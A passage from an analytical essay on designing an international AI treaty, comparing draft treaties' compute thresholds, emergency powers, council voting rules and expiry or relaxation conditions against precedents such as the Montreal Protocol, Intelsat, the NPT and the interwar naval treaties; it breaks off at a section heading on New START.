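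Suppose researchers publish a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 100. The draft's list of approved techniques would keep the method out of monitored runs, but the list does not apply below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A run just under that threshold could then match the capability of a run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, and an undeclared cluster of 16 H100 chips could finish the smaller run in about a week.

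The Director-General responds by lowering the monitoring threshold to 10^20 FLOP and the largest cluster that can go undeclared from 16 chips to four. Four chips would need about a month for a run of 10^22 FLOP. Universities and small companies now have to declare equipment that was exempt the day before. They must normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. When the agreement first takes effect, owners get 120 days to register their clusters and move them into monitored facilities. If the newly covered owners also got 120 days, the order would lapse 30 days into that period.

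The United States wants to keep the new limits, but China refuses. Its government says the evidence comes from a few small experiments, and it may also think that cheaper training helps its own developers, who have fewer chips. The Council needs consensus to keep them, so the old limits return after thirty days.

The United States then has few good options. Its inspectors can refuse to approve individual training runs in China, but only those above 10^22 FLOP. A formal complaint would fail because a smaller run breaks no limit. The United States could lower the thresholds for American developers alone, which would help their competitors. It could also ask the Director-General to issue the same order again, though the draft does not say whether this is allowed. If it is, a Director-General could turn an emergency power into a permanent one by renewing the order every month. China would probably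 reply that its veto over the technical body's decisions also covers a repeated order.

The drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until the Council agreed to end it. China would then have to persuade the United States to end the cut. This would give better protection against a sudden danger, but the Director-General and one Council member could keep an unnecessarily strict limit in place for years. The drafters could instead let the cut last for perhaps six months, giving the technical body time to test the new method and owners time to register their chips.

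The book draft's *Article III* includes the same thirty-day power but makes it harder for one government to end the change. Its Council has 24 hours to reach consensus. If it fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten of the 15 members are a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep the new threshold, and China alone could not block them.

Under the report draft, by contrast, an emergency change lasts only a month unless both leading powers agree to keep it.

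### The European Union's threshold of 10^25

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also contains a compute threshold that officials can change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may still train and sell the model, and it can try to rebut the presumption.

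Article 51 of the Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change this number through a delegated act. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. If neither objects, the new number applies in all 27 countries. No single government can veto the change, and no national parliament has to ratify it. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke it.

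The Commission had not used this power when the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and it does not appear to have changed the threshold since. It may feel little pressure to do so, because it can also designate individual models below the threshold if they are capable enough. Any change would also meet objections, since a lower threshold would burden more companies and critics would see a higher one as a retreat.

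Under the EU's founding treaties, legislators may delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law, and the Court of Justice can annul an act that goes further. In 2012 it annulled rules on patrols at sea borders, partly because they gave border guards powers over people that only the legislature could grant. A standing tribunal under an AI treaty could similarly check that a technical body stayed within its mandate. Governments might be more willing to delegate to that body if they could challenge its decisions before the tribunal.

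### Which AI rules belong in an annex

The drafts include best-guess numbers in the main text only to make the proposals easier to picture. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that many details of a real treaty would probably be settled outside the treaty, just as each country negotiates the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA. The precedents above suggest roughly the following division.

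| AI rule | Where it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Annex, within a range set by the main text | Better algorithms change what a given number permits |
| Size of clusters that owners must declare | Annex | It has to follow the training thresholds |
| Lists of AI chips and manufacturing equipment | Annex | New products appear every year |
| Methods for testing models | Annex, possibly with notified differences | Tests go out of date, and states can judge each other's results |
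| Approved training techniques | Annex, with a right to challenge a decision | A decision can favour one developer over another |
| Limits on a new activity, such as running models | Amendment | Parties have not yet accepted any such limit |
| The treaty's purpose, voting rules and council seats | Amendment | They determine who makes all the other decisions |
| Rights to buy chips or use models | Amendment | States may have joined in return for these rights |

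Deciding where a rule belongs is easier if the treaty sets a range. Its main text could let a treaty body move the training ceiling anywhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A parliament ratifying the treaty would then know the strictest and loosest limits it was accepting. If progress in algorithms made even 10^22 unsafe, the parties would need an amendment, but they would have seen the problem coming for some time.

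The two drafts do not always follow this division. In the book draft, the conference of the parties may revise annexes on the Council's recommendation. One annex divides the Council's ten elected seats among regions. The voting rules can be changed only if no party votes against the change, but the parties could apparently redistribute the seats through the easier annex procedure.

The report draft does not make clear whether the technical body may change the research ban. Article III lists the articles whose details the body may adjust, and Article VIII, on research, is not among them. Yet the Director-General's emergency power covers the boundaries of restricted research. A tribunal could conclude that the technical body may extend the ban in a crisis but cannot correct it afterwards.

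The technical body may also exempt activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles from the training ceiling if the Director-General considers them safe. A Council member can veto an exemption. An exemption for self-driving cars might pose little danger, but it would be worth a lot of money to countries that make the cars. The other parties would reasonably suspect that commercial interests had influenced the decision.

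### A climate charge in a shipping annex

Governments at the IMO have been arguing about whether a technical annex can include a charge on emissions. The proposed Net-Zero Framework would tighten standards for ship fuel and charge ships that exceed an emissions limit. The money would go to rewarding cleaner ships and helping countries vulnerable to climate change. The framework would be a new chapter in Annex VI of the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). States can normally accept changes to that annex by staying silent.

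Negotiators approved the draft in April 2025. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed it, and the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against governments that supported it. In October 2025 a majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. Some opponents also wanted states to accept the framework expressly, which would have removed the main advantage of using the annex.

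The IMO's environment committee met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then several delegations were arguing that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The meeting postponed adoption to October 2027, Arab News reported in *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the core design and blames a handful of governments for the delay.

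Accounts differ on what the meeting agreed. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says the closing session approved a weaker text. Arab News says a weaker alternative would still need approval in April before governments could adopt it in October. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the rules are expected to take effect 16 months after adoption, which would now mean early 2029.

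Tacit acceptance speeds up only what happens after governments adopt a change, so it could not help here. The opponents also have a reasonable legal argument that, while a fuel standard resembles the other rules in the annex, a charge that raises and redistributes large sums is more like a tax. Supporters can answer that a standard without a price would be hard to enforce, and that states could refuse to join a separate treaty. A fee on AI chips, or a fund to share AI's benefits, would probably cause the same argument if negotiators tried to introduce it through an annex.

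Governments that lose in a rule-making body may go to court. After the December meeting, Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, threatened to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

Setting a number can also be a political choice. A technical body could set a threshold just above the compute that one country's developers use and just below what their competitors need. No annex procedure can rule this out, but the body can at least publish its evidence, and a tribunal or a larger conference can review the decision.

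### Consent in advance and domestic law

When a parliament approves a treaty, it can't see the limits that a treaty body will set five years later. Critics of delegated rule-making argue that citizens then live under rules that nobody they elected has approved. For AI the rules could be drastic, since lowering a threshold might close a company or end a line of research.

The usual reply is that governments consented to the procedure and knew what it could change. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in 2001, when it held that NATO could adopt a new strategy without another vote in the German parliament because the strategy stayed within the programme that parliament had approved when Germany joined. The reply is convincing if the treaty clearly limits what the body can change. It is weaker if the body can redefine the treaty's subject, or if a small state would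 lose access to AI chips by leaving and so has little real choice about later changes.

Even a change that binds a state internationally may have no effect in its courts. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to phase it out by 2005 but let the parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. The parties had granted exemptions for American farmers on conditions that included drawing on existing stocks. The group argued that the EPA had allowed more new production than the conditions permitted.

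A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were political commitments and not law that an American judge could enforce. If they were law, the judges reasoned, an international body could change American law without Congress or the Senate, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, and Congress had already planned for adjustments. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out schedule if the parties to the Protocol speed up theirs. American companies then have to obey an American regulation, whether or not the international decision is itself law.

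Domestic law can also lag behind an international change. Canada was one of the three countries that proposed the Novichok listing, but the listing took effect for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after it took effect generally, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendements à la Convention sur l’interdiction de la mise au point*.

A delay of that length would defeat the thirty-day power in the AI drafts. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and revise it, which takes months. They can skip these steps in an emergency, but a company could still challenge the rule in court, and the order might lapse before the judges decided. Congress could pass a law that automatically applied whatever threshold was in force under the treaty, though the 2006 ruling suggests courts might object. Letting the president impose the same limit under American law would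 be safer, but a president who disliked the new threshold could then do nothing until the thirty days were over.

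## Who controls the rule-making body

A body that can change the rules can tighten them against latecomers, even though adaptable rules can look fairer to them than fixed ones. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 units of computing power, and the follower grows from 20 to 80 in two years and would soon catch up under a fixed ceiling of 100. If the leader controls the rule-making body, it can wait those two years, cut the ceiling to 80 and exempt chips already installed. The follower must then stop at 80, while the leader keeps 100 for as long as its chips last. The follower would struggle to prove bad faith, because better algorithms are a good reason to lower a ceiling.

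In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a rule like this for nuclear exports. He asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to any country that did not already have a working full-scale plant. The group decides by consensus, and Canada, which mines uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it, was among the governments that objected. In 2011 the group agreed instead on conditions such as NPT membership and stricter inspections, which do not depend on whether a country already has a plant. The need for consensus helped latecomers in this case because a country with similar interests was a member.

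A state needs a vote less if it can opt out of changes it dislikes. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, finds that adaptable treaties generally offer this kind of flexibility, at the risk of leaving members with different duties. A ceiling on AI training would have to bind everyone, so a state's main protection would be its influence over the body that sets the ceiling.

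### Two vetoes or fifteen votes

Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the United States and China on the Executive Council, but their report's draft treaty has no procedure for admitting them. Adding a seat would presumably require an amendment, which either country could veto, so each could keep out the other's allies. The Council may invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but those parties cannot vote. Only Council members pay for the coalition's regular budget.

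The United States and China would also know more than the other governments. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer's government must report all the code and data to the technical body, which shares information about declared runs with those two governments. A French company's methods could therefore reach the governments of its strongest competitors. Under the book draft, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation.

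The book draft's Council has 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) have permanent seats but no veto. The conference of all parties elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year.

If all 15 members vote on whether to keep an emergency threshold, eight votes decide, so the five permanent members need three others. If only the minimum of ten attend and all vote, six votes decide, so the five need one other. If one of those ten abstains and abstentions do not count as votes, the five could win by five votes to four.

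The same rules can also work against the permanent members. If all five stay away, the ten elected members still have a quorum, and six of them could set a threshold that binds the United States and China. The five could stop a meeting only if a sixth member also stayed away. The permanent members would also rarely vote as a bloc. If the United States, Britain and France opposed China and Russia in a full vote, the three would need five elected members to win, and China and Russia would need six.

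| Decision | Report draft | Book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency threshold after 30 days | The United States and China must both agree | A majority of those voting |
| Exempt an activity from the training ceiling | The Director-General can do so unless either country vetoes it | Two thirds of the Council |
| Appoint the Director-General | Both must agree | Two thirds of the Council |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Both must agree | A majority of the Council |
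| Amend the main text | Both must agree | Every party must accept |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* justifies the permanent seats by comparison with the NPT, arguing that the treaty would have failed without the five original nuclear-weapon states. The comparison fits AI less well because Britain, France and Russia would have permanent seats, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all important to chip production, would have to win elections. The IAEA's board instead reserves some seats for whichever countries are currently most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would let a country gain a seat as its industry grew.

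### A proposal for wider access

Suppose Kenya proposes that every party should have the right to rent a share of the world's AI computing power. Under the report draft, Kenya can only send the Council a recommendation. The United States might refuse because American companies own much of the equipment. China could then support Kenya without risk, knowing that the proposal would fail. If the United States and China did agree, the right would take effect at once, but on their terms.

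Under the book draft, Kenya can force formal consideration if a third of the parties support it, or 34 out of 100. Poorer countries could easily reach that number. A single objection would still defeat the right because it would change the main text, but opponents would have to object openly.

Kenya would have a better chance of getting a larger share of computing power if the original negotiators had put each party's share in an annex. Under the book draft, a full Council could recommend a larger share for poorer countries with eight votes, and the conference of the parties could adopt it over American objections. But the parties could later use the same procedure to take that share away, so a country that joined in return for guaranteed access might prefer a rule that is harder to change.

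The two drafts also treat exemptions from the training ceiling differently. Suppose a Brazilian laboratory wanted to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for tropical medicine, and the Director-General considered it safe. Under the report draft, the United States or China could veto the exemption. Under the book draft, the ten elected members could grant it even if all five permanent members voted against it, because ten is two thirds of 15. The five could block it if one elected member joined them.

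### How the ozone treaty shared control

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally gave extra weight to the countries that used the most ozone-damaging chemicals. If consensus failed, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of total consumption. Industrialised countries used the great majority of the chemicals, so no adjustment could pass without the support of some large users.

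China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person, but their consumption was growing and could have undone much of what the other countries achieved. They wanted money and technology to help their factories switch to substitutes. The Bush administration opposed a new fund at first but gave way shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990.

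In London, the parties kept the two-thirds vote but replaced the consumption test with a requirement, still in force, for separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which helps to pay for converting factories in poorer countries. The fund's executive committee has seven countries from each group and uses the same double majority if it cannot reach consensus. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

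A climate committee on loss and damage is similarly split, with ten members from industrialised countries and ten from other countries, according to UNFCCC's *ExCom Membership*.

The double majority once protected mainly developing countries, but it now gives more protection to the industrialised minority. About 150 of the Protocol's 198 parties are developing countries, so under an ordinary two-thirds rule they could outvote all the industrialised ones. The two-thirds requirement already lets developing countries block a proposal with 67 votes, fewer than half of their group.

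The old consumption test might have shifted power much further toward developing countries. They had longer to phase out CFCs, so by the late 1990s they would have accounted for most of the remaining consumption and much of the extra voting weight. An AI treaty that gave votes according to computing power would probably not shift power in this way, because it would limit training without requiring the leading countries to give up their chips.

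Requiring separate majorities of AI leaders and other countries would also make the outcome depend on how many countries count as leaders. If only the United States and China did, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto again. If the group also included seven countries with important chip industries or data centres, five of the nine votes would be enough, and the United States and China could be outvoted. They would probably resist that for the training ceiling, but might accept it for less sensitive decisions, such as how to spend a fund.

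The Multilateral Fund may be as useful a precedent as the voting rule, because recipient countries helped decide how to spend the money. An AI treaty could similarly finance access to computing power through a committee on which recipient countries had half the votes.

### Intelsat's temporary American majority

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system, and the state that led it later gave up much of its control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends considering Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

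The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone. It chose a joint system partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. But it left those countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote each. It negotiated with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia, and signed interim agreements with them in August 1964, two years after Congress approved the plan. COMSAT, a private company created by the US government, managed the system.

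Votes depended on expected use, estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes. New members together could receive no more than 17 per cent, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

The other members still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. If the other three supported the United States, European governments could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members decided most questions unanimously.

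In return for this control, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management after a transition lasting until 1979. They also created an assembly in which every member country had one vote.

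The permanent rules let a large majority of the governing board overrule the biggest user, the United States. An important decision needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors regardless of their weight. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block a decision under the first rule alone, but it needed at least three other governors to block one under the second.

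By then, the United States had already secured its most important choice, which was that Intelsat would use geostationary satellites. These stay above the same point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. The telephone company AT&T would have used lower satellites to serve mainly rich countries. Forethought suggests that the United States might again accept less influence later in return for control over early decisions. In an AI treaty, these decisions might include which old models to exempt and which training techniques to approve, and their effects could outlast the leading country's majority.

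The bargain also depended on the belief that the leader's advantage would shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to accept such a trade if it expects its dominance in AI to grow. If AI systems speed up AI research, the leader could be stronger when a promised renegotiation begins than when it signed the treaty.

Allocating votes in proportion to use could make matters worse. The leader, with 100 units to the follower's 20, would have 83 per cent of the votes. It could then use that majority to freeze both countries' stocks of chips, which would also freeze its share of the votes.

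Forethought uses Intelsat to show how a joint AGI project could work, without arguing that one is desirable. It suggests that, for military reasons, a few founding members might have full access to the technology and later members less. That may suit a group of close allies, but a treaty limiting training everywhere also needs rivals to cooperate, and they would have less reason to accept limited access.

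A related proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws heavily on Intelsat. It would give the project a monopoly on developing AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Giving one government a guaranteed majority would do little to prevent such a dictatorship unless the most important decisions also required allied votes.

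### The case for great-power control

Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect who has power over AI, and that no agreement can work without both the United States and China. Neither is likely to let a council of smaller states decide whether its rival is cheating. If both hold a veto, neither can loosen the limits alone, and each can rely on its own intelligence services for verification. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a more centralised design but acknowledges that governments may not trust an international agency with so much authority.

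The argument that a small council can change the rules quickly depends on members having vetoes. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, it passes 81 per cent of the time with two vetoes, 59 per cent with five and 21 per cent with 15. But 15 members voting by majority would almost always accept it.

Small groups also need some common purpose, and the United States and China agree on much less than the members of the G7 do. Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7 can often act faster partly because their members already agree on a lot.

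The stronger argument is that the two powers must be willing to join. The United States might never accept the book draft if eight other governments could lower its training ceiling. This justifies a veto over the ceiling better than it justifies control over other matters, such as judging complaints or deciding what poorer countries receive.

### The case against it, and the objections of 2026

The United States and China could not enforce a worldwide limit alone. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only these two stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in most other countries.

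Some of those countries have considerable leverage. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC hold positions in the chip supply chain that Forethought calls currently irreplaceable. Countries that host large data centres would also have to admit inspectors. If such countries stayed out because they had no vote, the coalition could lose track of chips or the machines that make them.

Taiwan would be especially difficult to include. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, much as it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. But under their draft, Chinese inspectors must approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. If this applied to Taiwan, China, which claims the island, could veto Taiwanese developers' training runs above that threshold.

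A separate objection is that even if the United States and China chose sensible limits, countries with no say in them might see them as illegitimate and meant to hold other countries back. A government that distrusts a rule is also less likely to share intelligence about violations or close down a local company that breaks it. A council with elected members would give dissatisfied states a chance to change the decision, though it would not remove their distrust.

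Governments and commentators raised these concerns in 2026. The leaders who launched the September call wanted an institution within the United Nations framework, while the United States and China set up their own dialogue. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion article published after the September summit, warns that this dialogue could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It notes that India has consistently argued against using AI governance to freeze the gap in capabilities, although India did not join the September call.

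The Tribune argues that the rivalry between the United States and China gives India influence, because both want access to markets such as India's. It recommends that India use this influence now to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold", before the two powers settle the definitions between themselves. Under a treaty like the report draft, India would have the most influence before it joined. As a member, it could recommend a different threshold but not vote on it, so it would need to make a seat or a firm guarantee of access a condition of joining.

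## Expiry, review and withdrawal

A country that joins a treaty without a vote on its rules can still put pressure on the other members if the treaty needs its consent to continue, or if the country can withdraw. Both options exist even when the treaty's rules are fixed, because letting an agreement lapse requires no new text.

Governments will often disagree about whether an old agreement still suits them, so it matters a great deal what happens when they cannot resolve the disagreement. This differs between treaties.

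| Treaty or proposal | How long it lasts | If the parties cannot agree on its future | Notice a party must give to leave or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until the end of 1936 at least | It ends for everyone after one party gives notice | Two years |
| NPT | 25 years at first, indefinitely since 1995 | It continues unchanged | Three months |
| New START | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | It ends | Three months |
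| Report draft | Unlimited | It continues unchanged | Twelve months, and the leaver gives up its AI chips |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, possibly two more | It ends | Four months |

If a treaty has no clause on termination or withdrawal, the parties can end it at any time by unanimous consent. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a single state cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state might instead plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change for an AI agreement is that an outside state gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the plea covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read Finke's paper would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this one.

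### Reviews that leave the text alone

The report draft requires a review conference three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that. The Executive Council must invite all parties, but only the Council can make amendments. The book draft's *Article XIV* has the same timetable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it falls by a factor of 27 between two conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter. Other proposals would review compute thresholds much more often. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty requires a meeting at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

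Meeting more often does not help if one government can block a decision. NPT members hold a review conference every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015 over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 because Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. Both times the treaty continued unchanged. A review can still produce evidence and voluntary measures, but if the parties disagree, the existing text stays in force, which favours the states that like it.

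### How the NPT became permanent

The NPT once had a stronger form of review. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany objected to giving up nuclear weapons forever when they could not know how alliances and technology would develop. The negotiators compromised on 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

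That conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and some other non-aligned countries preferred renewable 25-year periods, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. Canada collected signatures from more than a hundred parties in favour of indefinite extension, which made it clear that the proposal had a majority, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

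In return for the other countries' consent, the conference also adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that included the goal of a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on creating a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty on time, but they have never created the Middle East zone.

The decision entrenched the five nuclear-weapon states' position in the sense defined earlier. Until 1995, a simple majority could have set a new end date for the treaty. After that, any change required an amendment that each of the five could veto. Most countries without nuclear weapons supported the decision anyway. They worried about their neighbours as well as the five, and a treaty that might lapse every 25 years would have protected them less.

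### Short terms, hard bargains and learning

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) why a longer agreement can be easier to enforce but harder to reach. States have to choose one of several possible agreements and then keep it. Scholars had long argued that states are more likely to keep promises when they expect to deal with each other for many years, because a state that cheats would lose future cooperation. Fearon added that the same expectation gives states more reason to hold out for better terms at the start.

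Suppose two states each want their own version of a treaty. Getting its preferred version is worth 2 units a year to each state, and every year without a treaty costs each of them 5. If the treaty will last five years, the better version is worth 10 units in total, and if it will last twenty, it is worth 40. In a simple model where each side waits for the other to give in, the expected delay is

D = G / 2c

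where G is the total value of winning the standoff and c is the yearly cost of waiting. The five-year treaty takes one year to conclude on average, and the twenty-year treaty takes four.

A short term makes a treaty harder to enforce. If cheating brings a party a one-time gain of 8 units but ends a treaty worth 5 units a year to it, a party that cheated with five years left would lose 25 units, more than it gained. With one year left it would lose only 5, so the party would be better off cheating. Its partners can foresee this and may stop complying even earlier.

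The first half of the argument depends on what the parties expect to happen when the treaty expires. If they think they will renew it unchanged, they will bargain almost as hard as they would over a permanent one. A five-year AI treaty might also have effects that outlast it, for instance if during those years one developer gains a lead that nobody can close.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), which uses the NPT as a case, Barbara Koremenos gives a different reason for limited terms. She models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its benefits. They can try it for a while, see who gains, and then renegotiate the division. Limited terms become more attractive as this uncertainty grows, and less attractive if renegotiation is costly or if so much else is changing that the parties cannot tell what the agreement has done.

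In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. As she had predicted, states chose finite terms more often when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk. The sample contains only concluded agreements, so it cannot show how many negotiations failed because states disagreed about duration.

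Her theory suggests a limited term for an AI treaty, because nobody knows whether a training ceiling would help the leader or its competitors. But the parties might learn little during that term. If Chinese developers caught up after three years under the ceiling, observers could credit the treaty, better domestic chips or stolen methods, and each government would prefer a different explanation in the renegotiation.

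### Finke's search for an ending

Finke's July 2026 paper deals with how limits on AI training should end, which most proposals leave open. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute. He also assumes that no party can remotely switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for a violation is a damaged reputation.

Finke examined nine earlier agreements: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, the Vienna Convention on ozone, and its Montreal Protocol. None contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before then.

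Finke therefore had to design such criteria himself. He calls a condition that raises the limit on training compute once it is met a "relaxation condition", and he imagines the limit rising in steps. He grades each type of condition by four tests. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to satisfy its wording without its intent. The second is verifiability, which means that all parties can tell whether the condition has been met. The third is how far it preserves national sovereignty, chiefly by leaving a state a plausible way out if it changes its mind. The fourth is whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

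| When the limits would loosen | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if all parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Once a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
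| Once safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| When parties accept conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these conditions would be open to manipulation. A group that wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose. If the joint project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

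The only highly accurate condition is also very hard to write down. Finke discusses a test in which hired attackers try to make an AI model produce harmful answers. In one such trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty's limits had depended on the first result, they would have been loosened too soon.

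Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Since nobody can yet write an accurate condition, he recommends having a new organisation do it. The training limit would apply from the start. During the first five years, the organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. These conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

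Requiring the parties' consent is meant to keep the conditions from being too lax or too strict, but it also favors whichever government cares least about the limit. A government that wants to resume large training runs can reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and let the limit expire. To avoid this, the others may accept conditions that are easy to meet. Finke suggests a chosen subset of parties could decide instead, but the negotiators would then have to agree on its members, as with the seats on the Executive Council.

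Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement that continues by default until conditions are safe. They suggest requirements such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot and still be too short. Under their draft, a government that likes the limits can keep them by refusing every change, even after the danger has passed.

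A precise relaxation condition would also give a standing tribunal a larger role. If the treaty raised the ceiling to 10^25 FLOP after three years without a serious incident, a state could ask judges to rule that this condition had been met. The ruling alone would raise the ceiling, and no party could veto the change. A vague condition such as "adequate safety" would require the judges to settle a scientific dispute, and governments might not accept the result.

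### Preparing for the day after

Finke admits that a known end date has a drawback, because developers who expect the limits to lapse will spend the last part of the term getting ready. He notes that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, so construction could begin a year before the end. Under a cap on training runs, the owners could legally run existing models on the new chips, then switch the chips to training on the first permitted day. Companies would also know exactly when to lobby governments against renewal.

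The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had this problem. Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the Washington treaty would stay in force until 31 December 1936, and then until two years after any party gave notice. One notice ended the treaty for all five parties, which had to hold a conference within a year. Japan gave notice after less than 13 years, though Finke places it at the end of a 24-year period. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, announced that the United States had received the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on 31 December 1936.

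Japan wanted to end the ratio that gave it a smaller fleet. According to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, it asked the other powers to give notice jointly and gave notice alone when they refused. Saito assured the Secretary that Japan had no plans for naval expansion and would seek a fairer treaty.

The Japanese navy had begun designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934. It displaced more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 35,000. Workers laid its keel in November 1937. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. A second naval treaty, from 1930, expired on the same day as those limits. Its Article 23, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, provided for a conference in 1935 to write a replacement. Japan walked out of that conference in January 1936, and Britain, the United States and France signed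 a weaker treaty without Japan.

A permanent treaty might not have restrained Japan either, since Japan could have built the ships in secret or broken the treaty openly. The two-year notice at least gave the other parties as much time to prepare as Japan had. An AI treaty would offer better protection if it raised the limit gradually, as Finke imagines for relaxing one. If the limit tripled every few months instead of disappearing overnight, a developer would gain less from having the largest idle data centre on the first day.

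### New START runs out

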